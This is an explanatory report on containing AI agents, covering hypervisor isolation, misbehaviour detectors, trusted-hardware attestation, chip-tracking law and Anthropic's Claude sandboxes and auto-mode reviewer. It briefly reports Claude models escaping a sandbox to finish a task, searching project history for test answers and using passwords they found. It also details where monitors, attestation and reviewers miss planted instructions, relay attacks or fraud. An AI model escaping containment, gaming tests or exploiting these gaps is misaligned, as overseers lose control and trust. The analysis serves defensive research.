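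At the severed level, the hypervisor can feed the model simulated replies and change its memory directly, so investigators can run a behavioural evaluation on the same system that triggered the alarm. They might restore the same state several times and change one input each time, for example by removing a planted comment. However, the design describes direct access only to the model cores' memory, and much of a large model's working state is in GPU memory.

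### The misbehaviour detector

In the design by Mickens and colleagues, a "black-box misbehavior detector" uses the hypervisor's observations to decide when to change the level. They do not specify how the detector works, but they include it in the trusted computing base, so Guillotine's security claims depend on it.

Much of the design works without the detector. The model cannot reach the hypervisor's memory or use a port it was never given, regardless of what anyone believes about its aims. Some triggers do not need the detector either. If the hypervisor fails one of its own internal checks, it restarts into the offline level. If an administrator orders a port closed or a core halted, the hardware can carry out the order without verifying the reason for it.

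The detector becomes essential once the model has a port it needs for its work, because the hypervisor must then check whether each request is reasonable, and the administrators need some reason to vote. If the detector misses the theft of a password, nobody uses the votes or kill switches, even though they are still available.

Isolation cannot stop harmful requests that pass through open ports if the detector misses them. Suppose the detector misses a share *m* of these requests, and the isolation fails to carry out a correct verdict with probability *c*. If the two failures are independent, the system stops a share (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*) of them. With perfect isolation, *c* is zero and the share is 1 − *m*, so a detector that misses one in five limits the system to stopping 80 per cent of these harmful requests.

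Mickens and colleagues sketch several detectors. Some would filter suspicious prompts from the model's inputs or remove harmful content from its outputs. Others would work inside the model, by changing its intermediate values as it computes a reply (activation steering) or by interrupting the computation when it enters a problematic region (circuit breaking). All of these come from research on model behaviour, and they expect the best choice to differ from model to model.

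Guillotine has an advantage over a kernel monitor because it can access the model's internal state. Runs A and B of the tidying agent may produce identical system calls but different internal values, in which case the proof that no monitor can separate them would not apply. But the detector must still interpret those values. Mickens and colleagues justify containment partly by arguing that methods for interpreting models are fragile and that a model's stated reasoning can misrepresent its actual reasoning. The same weaknesses would affect a detector built on those methods.

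False alarms matter too. If a model makes a million port requests a day and the detector wrongly flags one in ten thousand, it raises 100 false alarms daily. Operators could tolerate that if each alarm only triggered extra logging, but not if each one disconnected the machine.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose a more gradual response, in which the chip slows a suspect model down. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, a GPU common in data centres, cutting a shared cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance on a calculation typical of reading a prompt by as much as 80 per cent, so that it took about five times as long. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond had a similar effect on a calculation typical of writing a reply. Slowing a model would give people time to investigate a harm that needs a lot of computation,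 but the model could still send a password in one short message. Ma and Forzani concentrate on enforcement and treat detection as a separate, unsolved problem.

### What formal verification would add

Mickens and colleagues want the software hypervisor to be simple enough for formal verification, which is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every possible input. They cite seL4, a small operating system kernel that can also run virtual machines, as evidence that this is feasible. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) puts the kernel in the original proof at roughly 10,000 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the proofs also cover the machine code the processor runs.

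seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware must work as advertised, and the kernel must manage the hardware's caches and address translation correctly. The proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Because the model of the machine omits the details of caches, information could leak through cache timing despite the proofs. Guillotine's separate cores are intended to remove many of those leaks, so verification and special hardware would address different weaknesses. Someone would then have to show that the new hardware keeps the two sides apart.

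Amazon has since verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of a hypervisor in commercial use that separates customers' virtual machines on its Graviton5 servers. Mulligan (2025) announced it in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025, and InfoQ (2026) covered its general release the following June. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs. They prove that one virtual machine's private data stays hidden from other virtual machines, and that operations on those machines cannot alter it.

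The work shows that verification is possible in production systems, though with limits that matter for Guillotine. Saidi states in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that they assume a correct compiler and correct hardware. Chong and colleagues have not yet extended the proofs to managing attached devices or to the virtual interrupt controller. Guillotine depends heavily on both, since every request to a device passes through shared memory and an interrupt.

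Even a complete proof would cover only the boundary. The Nitro proof of confidentiality excludes information that the specification allows to leave, which would include an email that an agent sends through an open port. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) describes its aim as "formally verifying the cage, not the model's objectives", and uses an automated solver to look for arithmetic flaws in sandbox software.

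The detector is harder to verify. Mickens and colleagues call it a black box in their threat model but later make it part of the software hypervisor. If it is a large classifier, putting it there conflicts with Anderson's requirement that the trusted mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. Engineers could isolate the detector and prove that a fault in it cannot corrupt the rest of the hypervisor, but proving its verdicts correct would require a formal definition of malicious behaviour, which nobody has.

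### What Guillotine would cost

Guillotine needs processors that nobody makes. Mickens and colleagues require separate cores, memory and connections from the start. Their argument depends on this separation, which existing virtualisation hardware lacks. Son's description of Guillotine as a design for commodity hardware, with custom chips as a later step, does not match their proposal.

GPU access may be the hardest engineering problem. GPUs do most of the computation in running a large model, but the model cores could reach them only through the hypervisor. The design also rules out SR-IOV, a technique that gives a virtual machine direct use of part of a device. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* warns that this could create a serious bottleneck and notes that the paper proposing the design does not address it. Edera has a commercial interest because it sells hypervisors,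 but the objection is sound. The slowdown would depend on whether the hypervisor checks only short commands to the GPU or also copies and inspects the data.

Edera sees value in the simpler hypervisor. Because it serves a single model on dedicated cores, it does not have to share processor time among guests or emulate a full set of devices, which leaves less code to attack or verify. But Edera argues that an isolated model could still do harm through legitimate channels, for example by writing a convincing email.

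A model might also persuade a technician to alter the machine or attach new equipment, so Guillotine calls for tamper-resistant enclosures and regular inspections. Inspectors would have to look for added hardware as well as damage to the original equipment.

The design also depends on law, because an operator could avoid these costs by running the model on ordinary servers. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, writes that Guillotine was motivated by the lack of robust technical enforcement behind many AI safety policies. But Guillotine itself needs a policy to enforce its use, which Mickens and colleagues call the "policy hypervisor". Regulators would specify how to build such systems, require potentially dangerous models to run on them, and inspect the sites in person, much as inspectors check compliance with nuclear arms treaties. They could also check compliance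 through remote attestation. To encourage compliance, the law could reduce a company's liability if it followed the rules and harm occurred anyway.

### The nearest working prototype

Nobody appears to have built Guillotine, but one later paper tests a similar arrangement without citing it. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) respond to recent cases in which agents escaped from containers and ordinary virtual machines. They run the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Each is in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. All the agent's file and network requests go through the supervisor's virtual machine.

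The user lists in advance which files and destinations the agent may use. The agent receives fake passwords and access keys, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones only in approved requests. Even if the agent took over its whole virtual machine, including the kernel, it would still have only the fake ones. The supervisor also writes a log to an outside ledger and opens each new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has recorded that connection, so a later break-in could not erase the record.

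Airlock therefore implements much of what Guillotine proposes to do without a detector. Abdollahi and colleagues state that Airlock cannot establish the intent behind an action that the policy permits. It is also weaker than Guillotine in some respects. Its two virtual machines run on ordinary processor cores, and the researchers accept that some side channels remain. Its trusted computing base includes a full Linux kernel in the supervisor's machine, far larger than the small verified hypervisor that Guillotine calls for.

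No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so the researchers measured speed on a small development board that imitated those features in software. They ran each of 12 agent tasks six times.

| Measure | Agent and supervisor in one virtual machine | Airlock | Airlock with outside ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
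| Mean time on local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | Not reported |

Airlock added 33 per cent to the time for local work but only 7 per cent to the whole task, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for a model on a remote server. Throughput for large transfers between the agent and its supervisor was 51 to 70 per cent lower than within a single virtual machine.

These figures suggest that supervising an agent's files and connections from a separate machine adds acceptable overhead. Guillotine's overhead is still uncertain because it would also place the model's GPU traffic behind the supervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues base their case for security on the design. Their experiments timed ordinary tasks and did not test the boundary against a hostile agent.

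## What trusted hardware can prove about an agent

Airlock's users depend on a supervisor that runs on someone else's machine. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can give them evidence about that supervisor through remote attestation. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey systems that run agents or their models in TEEs, an approach known as confidential computing. They judge it a useful but partial defence, and note that most of the evidence comes from systems that answer single prompts rather than agents that use tools.

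### Who a TEE protects

The processor encrypts a trusted execution environment's memory, so even the hypervisor cannot read it. Intel's SGX encloses part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine. A company can move an existing agent into a protected virtual machine without rewriting it, but everything inside that machine then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

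A large model also needs protection on the GPU. With NVIDIA's H100, the processor's TEE encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which holds it in a protected region of its memory. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which this reduced throughput by 4 to 8 per cent. Most tests used models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the slowdown for the largest models is less certain.

An agent depends on outside tools, storage and web services, which Forough and colleagues place outside the protected boundary or only partly inside it. Martinez's claim that GPU protection "closes the last major gap in the end-to-end trust architecture" is therefore too strong for agents. The claim appears in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, written for the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

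All of this protects the agent from the machine's operator, whereas oversight has to protect other people from the agent. The main adversary in the survey is a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor and wants to read a customer's prompts, steal a model's weights or alter a tool's output. A TEE does not stop an agent from deleting files on a server it can log in to, or from writing a fraudulent email. It also hides the agent's memory equally well whether the agent is malicious or well-behaved.

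### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets a distant party, the verifier, check what a TEE is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure and apply it to an agent's safety filter. With a key released at the end, it works like this:

1. The verifier reviews the program and calculates its hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one byte.
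2. When the machine loads the program, the TEE calculates the hash itself. This is the measurement, *m*.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
4. The program requests an attestation document containing *m*, the nonce and any data the program wants to add. To tie the document to one answer, it can add *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the input and *r* is the output.
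5. The TEE signs the document with a key that the operator cannot obtain. A chain of certificates links this key to the company that runs or makes the platform.
6. The verifier checks the signature chain, compares *m* with the approved value and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the same three checks.
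7. If every check succeeds, a key broker releases a password or encryption key to the program. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* recommends brokers of this kind, which withhold the key if the environment does not match an approved policy.

The nonce stops an operator from attesting the approved program, replacing it and then presenting the old document again.

Jin and colleagues tested their implementation by changing a line of the filter's code, a byte of the attestation document or the agent's answer. Verification failed in all 10 trials that changed the code and in all 100 trials of each other change.

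Users must also trust the company whose certificates back the signature, which for TDX is Intel. Jin and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, whose certificates lead to Amazon. Their users are protected from a dishonest agent developer but must trust Amazon and its hypervisor.

### What the signature covers

A successful check shows that a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE), with a known firmware version, loaded a particular program and configuration. The check covers only what the TEE measured. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the TEE measures the safety filter, which loads first. The developer's agent loads afterwards and is not measured, so that its prompts can stay private. A user can therefore verify the filter but learns nothing about the agent from the check.

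The same gap can apply to the model. In these experiments, the agent called GPT-5.1 through a remote service. The TEE measured the code that specified how to make the call, but could not measure the weights the service used. *AI Identity* (2026) treats proving that a specific model produced a specific output as a separate problem from proving that an agent is running specific code.

If the TEE does measure the weights, the hash identifies the model but doesn't describe how it behaves. Attestation can prove which software is running, which is narrower than Martinez's claim that it "doesn't just claim security, it proves it". As Forough and colleagues point out, a TEE will faithfully run a model with a harmful goal. A model poisoned during training will still pass attestation, because its hash matches that of the poisoned weights the verifier approved.

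Knowing the exact model is still useful for behavioural evaluation. If a deployed system attests the same hash as the weights a tester evaluated, a customer knows that the results belong to that model and not to a different one sold under the same name. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on "attestable audits", which give users this assurance. The customer still has to decide whether the test tasks resemble real use.

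Attestation also cannot show that an agent will resist a hostile document. Ordinary server software keeps the program separate from the data it processes, but an agent's model chooses the next tool call based on whatever text it has read. A planted comment can therefore redirect the tidying agent without changing the code and weights that the TEE measured, so the measurement stays the same.

Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. A TEE would not have solved the underlying problem, because the email reached the model as ordinary input.

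Delegation makes the problem harder. A user may give a job to one agent, which passes part of it to a second agent, which calls a tool on a third machine. Each machine could attest its code, but Forough and colleagues know of no standard way to prove that the final action stayed within the user's request. The request travels as ordinary text, so any agent along the way could have misread or changed it.

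### Attesting actions instead of code

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, try to fill this gap by checking what the agent does. They consider supercomputers, where an agent inherits its user's access to files from several projects. An attacker can leave instructions in a shared file, and an agent that obeys them will still have valid credentials. The site has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to the model's provider, and the agent can then send data out through it.

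The AEGIS system begins with a list of permitted files, network destinations, tools and data volumes. eBPF programs on each machine record the agent's system calls, and AEGIS sends signed bundles of this evidence to a central verifier at set intervals. AEGIS can slow the job, remove its file access, suspend it or end it, depending on how serious a violation is. The verifier also compares agents and raises an alert if one writes to a file that another soon reads.

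Li and colleagues report that AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack they implemented and raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows they tested. The permitted-action rules alone detected 75 per cent of attacks. Detecting the rest required signatures of known attack patterns, so the overall result is weaker evidence of how well AEGIS would detect unfamiliar attacks.

With a one-second interval, the median detection time was under a second. That is fast enough to interrupt a large transfer, but an agent could send a password before the verifier receives the evidence.

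In AEGIS, "attestation" means signed evidence about actions, so the approach has the same limits as the kernel monitors described earlier. An agent that follows a planted instruction still passes if the instruction requires only actions on the permitted list.

Some designs use the term "attestation" loosely. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions just before the model runs. These checks are unsigned, run in the same process as the agent and involve no hardware measurement. The paper argues that a signature would add nothing, since no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. This is reasonable in a simulation, but on a real server, an operator who controlled the process could change both the agent and the check, and an outsider could not tell.

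### Attesting the guard

Attestation is more useful for oversight when it measures the program that checks the agent's actions rather than the agent itself. A policy engine that approves tool calls can be ordinary code with fixed rules. A reviewer can read that code and work out how it will treat a request, which nobody can do for a large model. Attestation then shows that the running program is the one the reviewer read.

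Omega, one of the more complete systems in the survey by Forough and colleagues, runs agents in virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, with confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs. It checks a written policy inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) before any tool call proceeds, and it requires tools to attest themselves. In Omega's evaluation, attackers could easily impersonate tool servers that had no attestation.

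Jin and colleagues designed a system for people who use agents offered online. The developer of such an agent may claim to run a safety filter but leave it out to save money. With this system, a user can ask the agent's chat account for an attestation document and check that the filter ran before the answer arrived. Checking the document takes about 5 milliseconds.

| Measure | Ordinary server | With attested filter |
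|---|---|---|
| Mean time to check content with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms |
| Mean time to generate a reply to the same test prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms |
| Time to create the attestation document | Not applicable | 98 ms |
| Cost of the server per hour | $0.0104 | $0.192 |

The delay is tolerable for a chatbot, but the server costs about 18 times as much, mainly because the whole protected system has to fit in memory.

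The filter's accuracy is a bigger limitation. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was safe. An attestation shows that the filter ran but doesn't make it more accurate. Users also need the source code to check the measurement, so a dishonest developer can search the same code for ways around the filter. The researchers therefore warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

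The guard must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can run commands inside the same TEE may be able to bypass it after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts, not executable code. Airlock's separate virtual machines address the same risk for agents that need to run programs.

Attestation can likewise show that a logging program is the one an auditor approved, but the operator might still delete the log once it leaves the TEE. BlockA2A, another system in the survey, therefore combines TEEs with records on a blockchain. Even an approved logger keeps an incomplete record if some actions bypass it.

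### A bank's payment key

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers, and its bank accepts any payment signed with a secret key. The company could attest the agent before giving it the key, as the Confidential Computing Consortium recommends for agent credentials. This would stop a cloud administrator from copying the key, but the agent could still sign any payment requested in a fake invoice that it mistook for a real one.

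A safer design gives the key to a small approval gate. The gate pays suppliers on a fixed list, up to a total of £10,000 a day, and requires an employee's digital signature for anything else. The agent can only submit requests.

1. The bank reviews the gate's code, list and limits, and records their combined measurement.
2. The company starts the gate in a TEE. The gate creates a temporary pair of encryption keys, one public and one private.
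3. The bank sends a nonce. The gate returns an attestation document containing its measurement, the nonce and the temporary public key.
4. The bank checks the document, encrypts the payment key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the gate can decrypt it.
5. The agent requests a payment. The gate applies its rules and, if they allow the payment, signs it.

The temporary key prevents a relay attack, in which an operator forwards a genuine gate's attestation but has the payment key sent to another program. In its submission to the US standards agency, *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, the Confidential Computing Consortium reports that attackers have found relay and replay weaknesses in some existing protocols for attested connections.

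| Event | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator changes the gate's code to raise the limit | The bank withholds the key | The measurement no longer matches |
| The operator runs the gate on an ordinary server | The bank withholds the key | No TEE can sign the document |
| The agent asks to pay an unknown account | The gate waits for an employee's signature | The account is not on the list |
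| The operator raises the limit in a file that the gate loads after the measurement | The gate applies the higher limit | The measurement covers only the original code and settings |
| The operator restarts the gate with an old copy of its records | The gate may allow another £10,000 that day | The code is genuine but its running total is out of date |
| A fake invoice persuades the agent to pay a listed supplier £9,000 for goods nobody ordered | The gate signs the payment | The payment follows the rules |

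The bank can prevent changes to the limit by including every setting in the measurement. To prevent the use of old records, it could keep the daily total itself or require a counter that can only increase. Forough and colleagues describe such rollbacks as a serious weakness for agents in general, because an agent with outdated memory can still pass attestation.

The £9,000 payment is harder to prevent. The gate would have to check whether the company ordered the goods, perhaps against a purchasing database that the agent cannot edit. That would stop this fraud but not one involving a false purchase order. The gate still limits losses to £10,000 a day without an employee's approval, whatever leads the agent to pay, provided the gate and its records are correct.

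### Hidden memory and the need to monitor

The protection that keeps a cloud administrator from accessing an agent's data also interferes with monitoring. The consortium acknowledges in its submission that many monitoring tools inspect a program's memory from outside, which confidential computing is designed to prevent. The platform also cannot check for tampering by measuring a confidential program while it runs. Ordinary virtual machines cause a milder version of this problem for security software on the host.

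Guillotine lets its hypervisor inspect the model's memory instead of hiding that memory from it, so a customer with confidential data would have to trust whoever controls the hypervisor.

The conflict is less severe if the cloud provider and the company deploying the agent are different organisations. The company can put its own monitor inside the TEE, where it can read the memory, and attest the monitor along with the agent. The cloud provider still can't read the data. But the agent and the monitor then share a protected area, so an agent that takes over the system inside it could disable the monitor.

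A separate supervisor, as in Airlock, avoids this by watching the agent's requests from outside. But it cannot read the agent's memory directly, so it misses any evidence there of why the agent made a request. AEGIS would also have to change for agents in protected virtual machines, because its eBPF programs run on the host and the agent's system calls would go to the kernel inside the virtual machine.

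The cloud provider can still slow a protected virtual machine or shut it down, so Forough and colleagues list denial of service among the problems that TEEs do not solve. This partly helps oversight, because a provider that cannot read an agent's memory can still stop the agent. But a dishonest provider can also stop an attested guard, so anything that depends on the guard should refuse to act without it, as the bank does when it receives no signature.

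People with physical access to the hardware may also be able to defeat some of these protections, and Forough and colleagues treat this as a remaining risk.

### Location, metering and flexible guarantees

Trusted hardware could also help governments check where powerful chips are and what they are used for at large scale. Researchers and lawmakers have discussed three main mechanisms for this.

Location verification estimates where a chip is. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool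 Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

With compute metering, a chip would count its operations and sign the total, so that an inspector could detect a large training run. With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure would check the chip's work against agreed rules and could block work that broke them. The parties could update the rules later, for example to change the maximum size of a training run.

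Location verification is the closest to widespread use. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, by Nvidia's count, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply.

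The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes an earlier committee version of the bill, from March, that would have accepted periodic on-site audits instead of a mechanism built into the chip. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that operators could move smuggled chips before a predictable inspection. This seems a fair criticism of any scheme that relies on audits alone.

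Industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its later announcement supports his account, at least for software-based tracking.

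In early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The mechanism the act describes has to verify diversion but does not have to meter or restrict what a chip computes.

Even a chip with all three mechanisms would reveal little about a particular agent's actions. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, or word fragment, it writes. A 300-token report from the tidying agent would take about 60 trillion operations, and adding a stolen password would increase the total by only a few per cent. A signed count of operations could help a regulator find an undeclared training run, and a location check could show that the chip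 was in an approved data centre, but neither would show whether the report contained the password.

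## How Anthropic contains Claude in three products

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells agents that many people use, so its products have faced attacks and mistakes that a research prototype has not. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) compares limits on an agent's environment with defences that rely on the model, and describes where each failed. The figures are the company's own. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, welcomed the account because sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust them.

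Anthropic separates the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It calls the most damage an agent could do its blast radius. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius grows as people give agents more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

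Limits on the environment cap the damage from a failure whatever its cause, and Anthropic has reason to count the model itself as a possible cause. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic has observed that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to block.

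### The three designs

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session. The container uses gVisor, software that handles most of a program's system calls itself so that few of them reach the host's kernel. The code cannot access the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own infrastructure and isolate customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files.

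Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the developer's machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox built on operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can write only inside the project folder and have no network access by default. The limits also cover any program a command starts, which is why NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating system controls.

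Claude Cowork does general office work, and many of its users cannot evaluate a shell command. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that does not depend on their judgement, a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, files and processes, running on the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The user selects folders to share and can make them read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent took full control of the virtual machine.

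| Product | Where the code runs | Blast radius | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A short-lived container on Anthropic's servers | The container | Time to start it, and no access to the user's files |
| Claude Code | An operating system sandbox on the user's machine | The local workspace | Little delay, but the user must understand shell commands |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's machine | The shared folders | Time to start a full virtual machine, and less visibility for security staff |

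The blast radius in each row holds only if the agent's actions go through the boundary. In the first version of Cowork, the harness ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to grant an exception. Claude Code, by contrast, has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

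Under Cowork's stricter arrangement, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness onto the user's machine and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and destinations the code can reach. Anthropic also moved out the local connectors that link Claude to other programs, and now treats them like any other software a user installs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that Cowork's web search and web page tools bypass the network limits entirely. Anderson's requirement that every action pass through the check is therefore met for the code Claude runs, but not for everything Cowork does.

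### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's first safeguard, the permission prompt, depended on the user's attention. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93 per cent of these prompts. Within weeks of launch, it also noticed approval fatigue, meaning that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading them. Inserting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test like this with 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after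 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own code at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. But even the early rate was low, so fatigue within a session explains only part of the problem. The form of the question may matter too. By August 2026, real users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted.

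The sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because a command that cannot leave the project folder or use the network can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. The figure does not show whether people read the remaining prompts any more carefully.

Many users avoid the prompts in other ways. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and Anthropic finds that experienced users do so roughly twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, which suggests they watch its general direction instead of checking each step. That requires them to notice when the agent goes off course, which becomes harder as its commands get longer and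 one person runs several agents at once.

Independent evidence suggests that approvals are still worth having if the reviewer pays attention. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, on tasks with planted attacks, using GLM-5.2 as the agent in each. When a separate model reviewed permission requests, the attacks achieved 29.2 per cent of the effects the researchers checked for, compared with 95.6 per cent when the harness skipped approvals. The agents passed 77.1 per cent of the checks on their legitimate work with the reviewer and 95.4 per cent without approvals, so the reviewer also blocked some useful actions.

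### The automatic reviewer

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue was auto mode, in which a second model reviews tool calls in place of the user. In August 2026 the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project go ahead without review.
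2. For other calls, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that it cannot talk the reviewer into approving, and the tool results, so that hostile text in a web page or file cannot reach the reviewer.
3. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and tends towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the call, a slower second pass reasons about it before deciding.
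5. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

The reviewer stopped about 83 per cent of overeager acts, meaning steps the user had not authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find. It blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The 83 per cent comes from 52 real cases in employees' sessions. These were not a random sample, since they include only acts that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Even with a random sample of this size, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

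Anthropic has also reported results from larger or more hostile tests, which used different versions of the reviewer.

| Test of auto mode | Cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager acts | 52 | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer | Not stated | 7% |

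In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Unlike a kernel monitor, the reviewer has access to the user's request, but it must interpret what the user meant, and ordinary requests are often vague about how far the agent may go.

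Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this weakness with 128 requests whose aim was clear but whose scope or risk was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81 per cent. The researchers chose difficult cases, so this figure is a poor guide to everyday use and is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent. Machine Heart also reports that many of the risky changes were made through edits to project files, which auto mode does not review. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can check them later through version control. That works for source code, but a changed configuration file may take effect before anyone looks at it.

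A command can also do more than its name suggests. In one test from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote part of the project's source code, and auto mode allowed it. A different reviewer blocked the command after receiving a short report on what it did in a sandboxed trial run. The agent then copied the files itself and completed the job safely. In this case the environment gave the reviewer evidence that the command's text lacked, in addition to limiting the agent. The trial run added about half a second to each command that the reviewer allowed.

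### Resistance to planted instructions

A prompt injection is an attack through planted instructions. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can adjust each attempt based on earlier ones, the success rate was 5 to 6 per cent.

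Repetition alone could account for that rise. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%.

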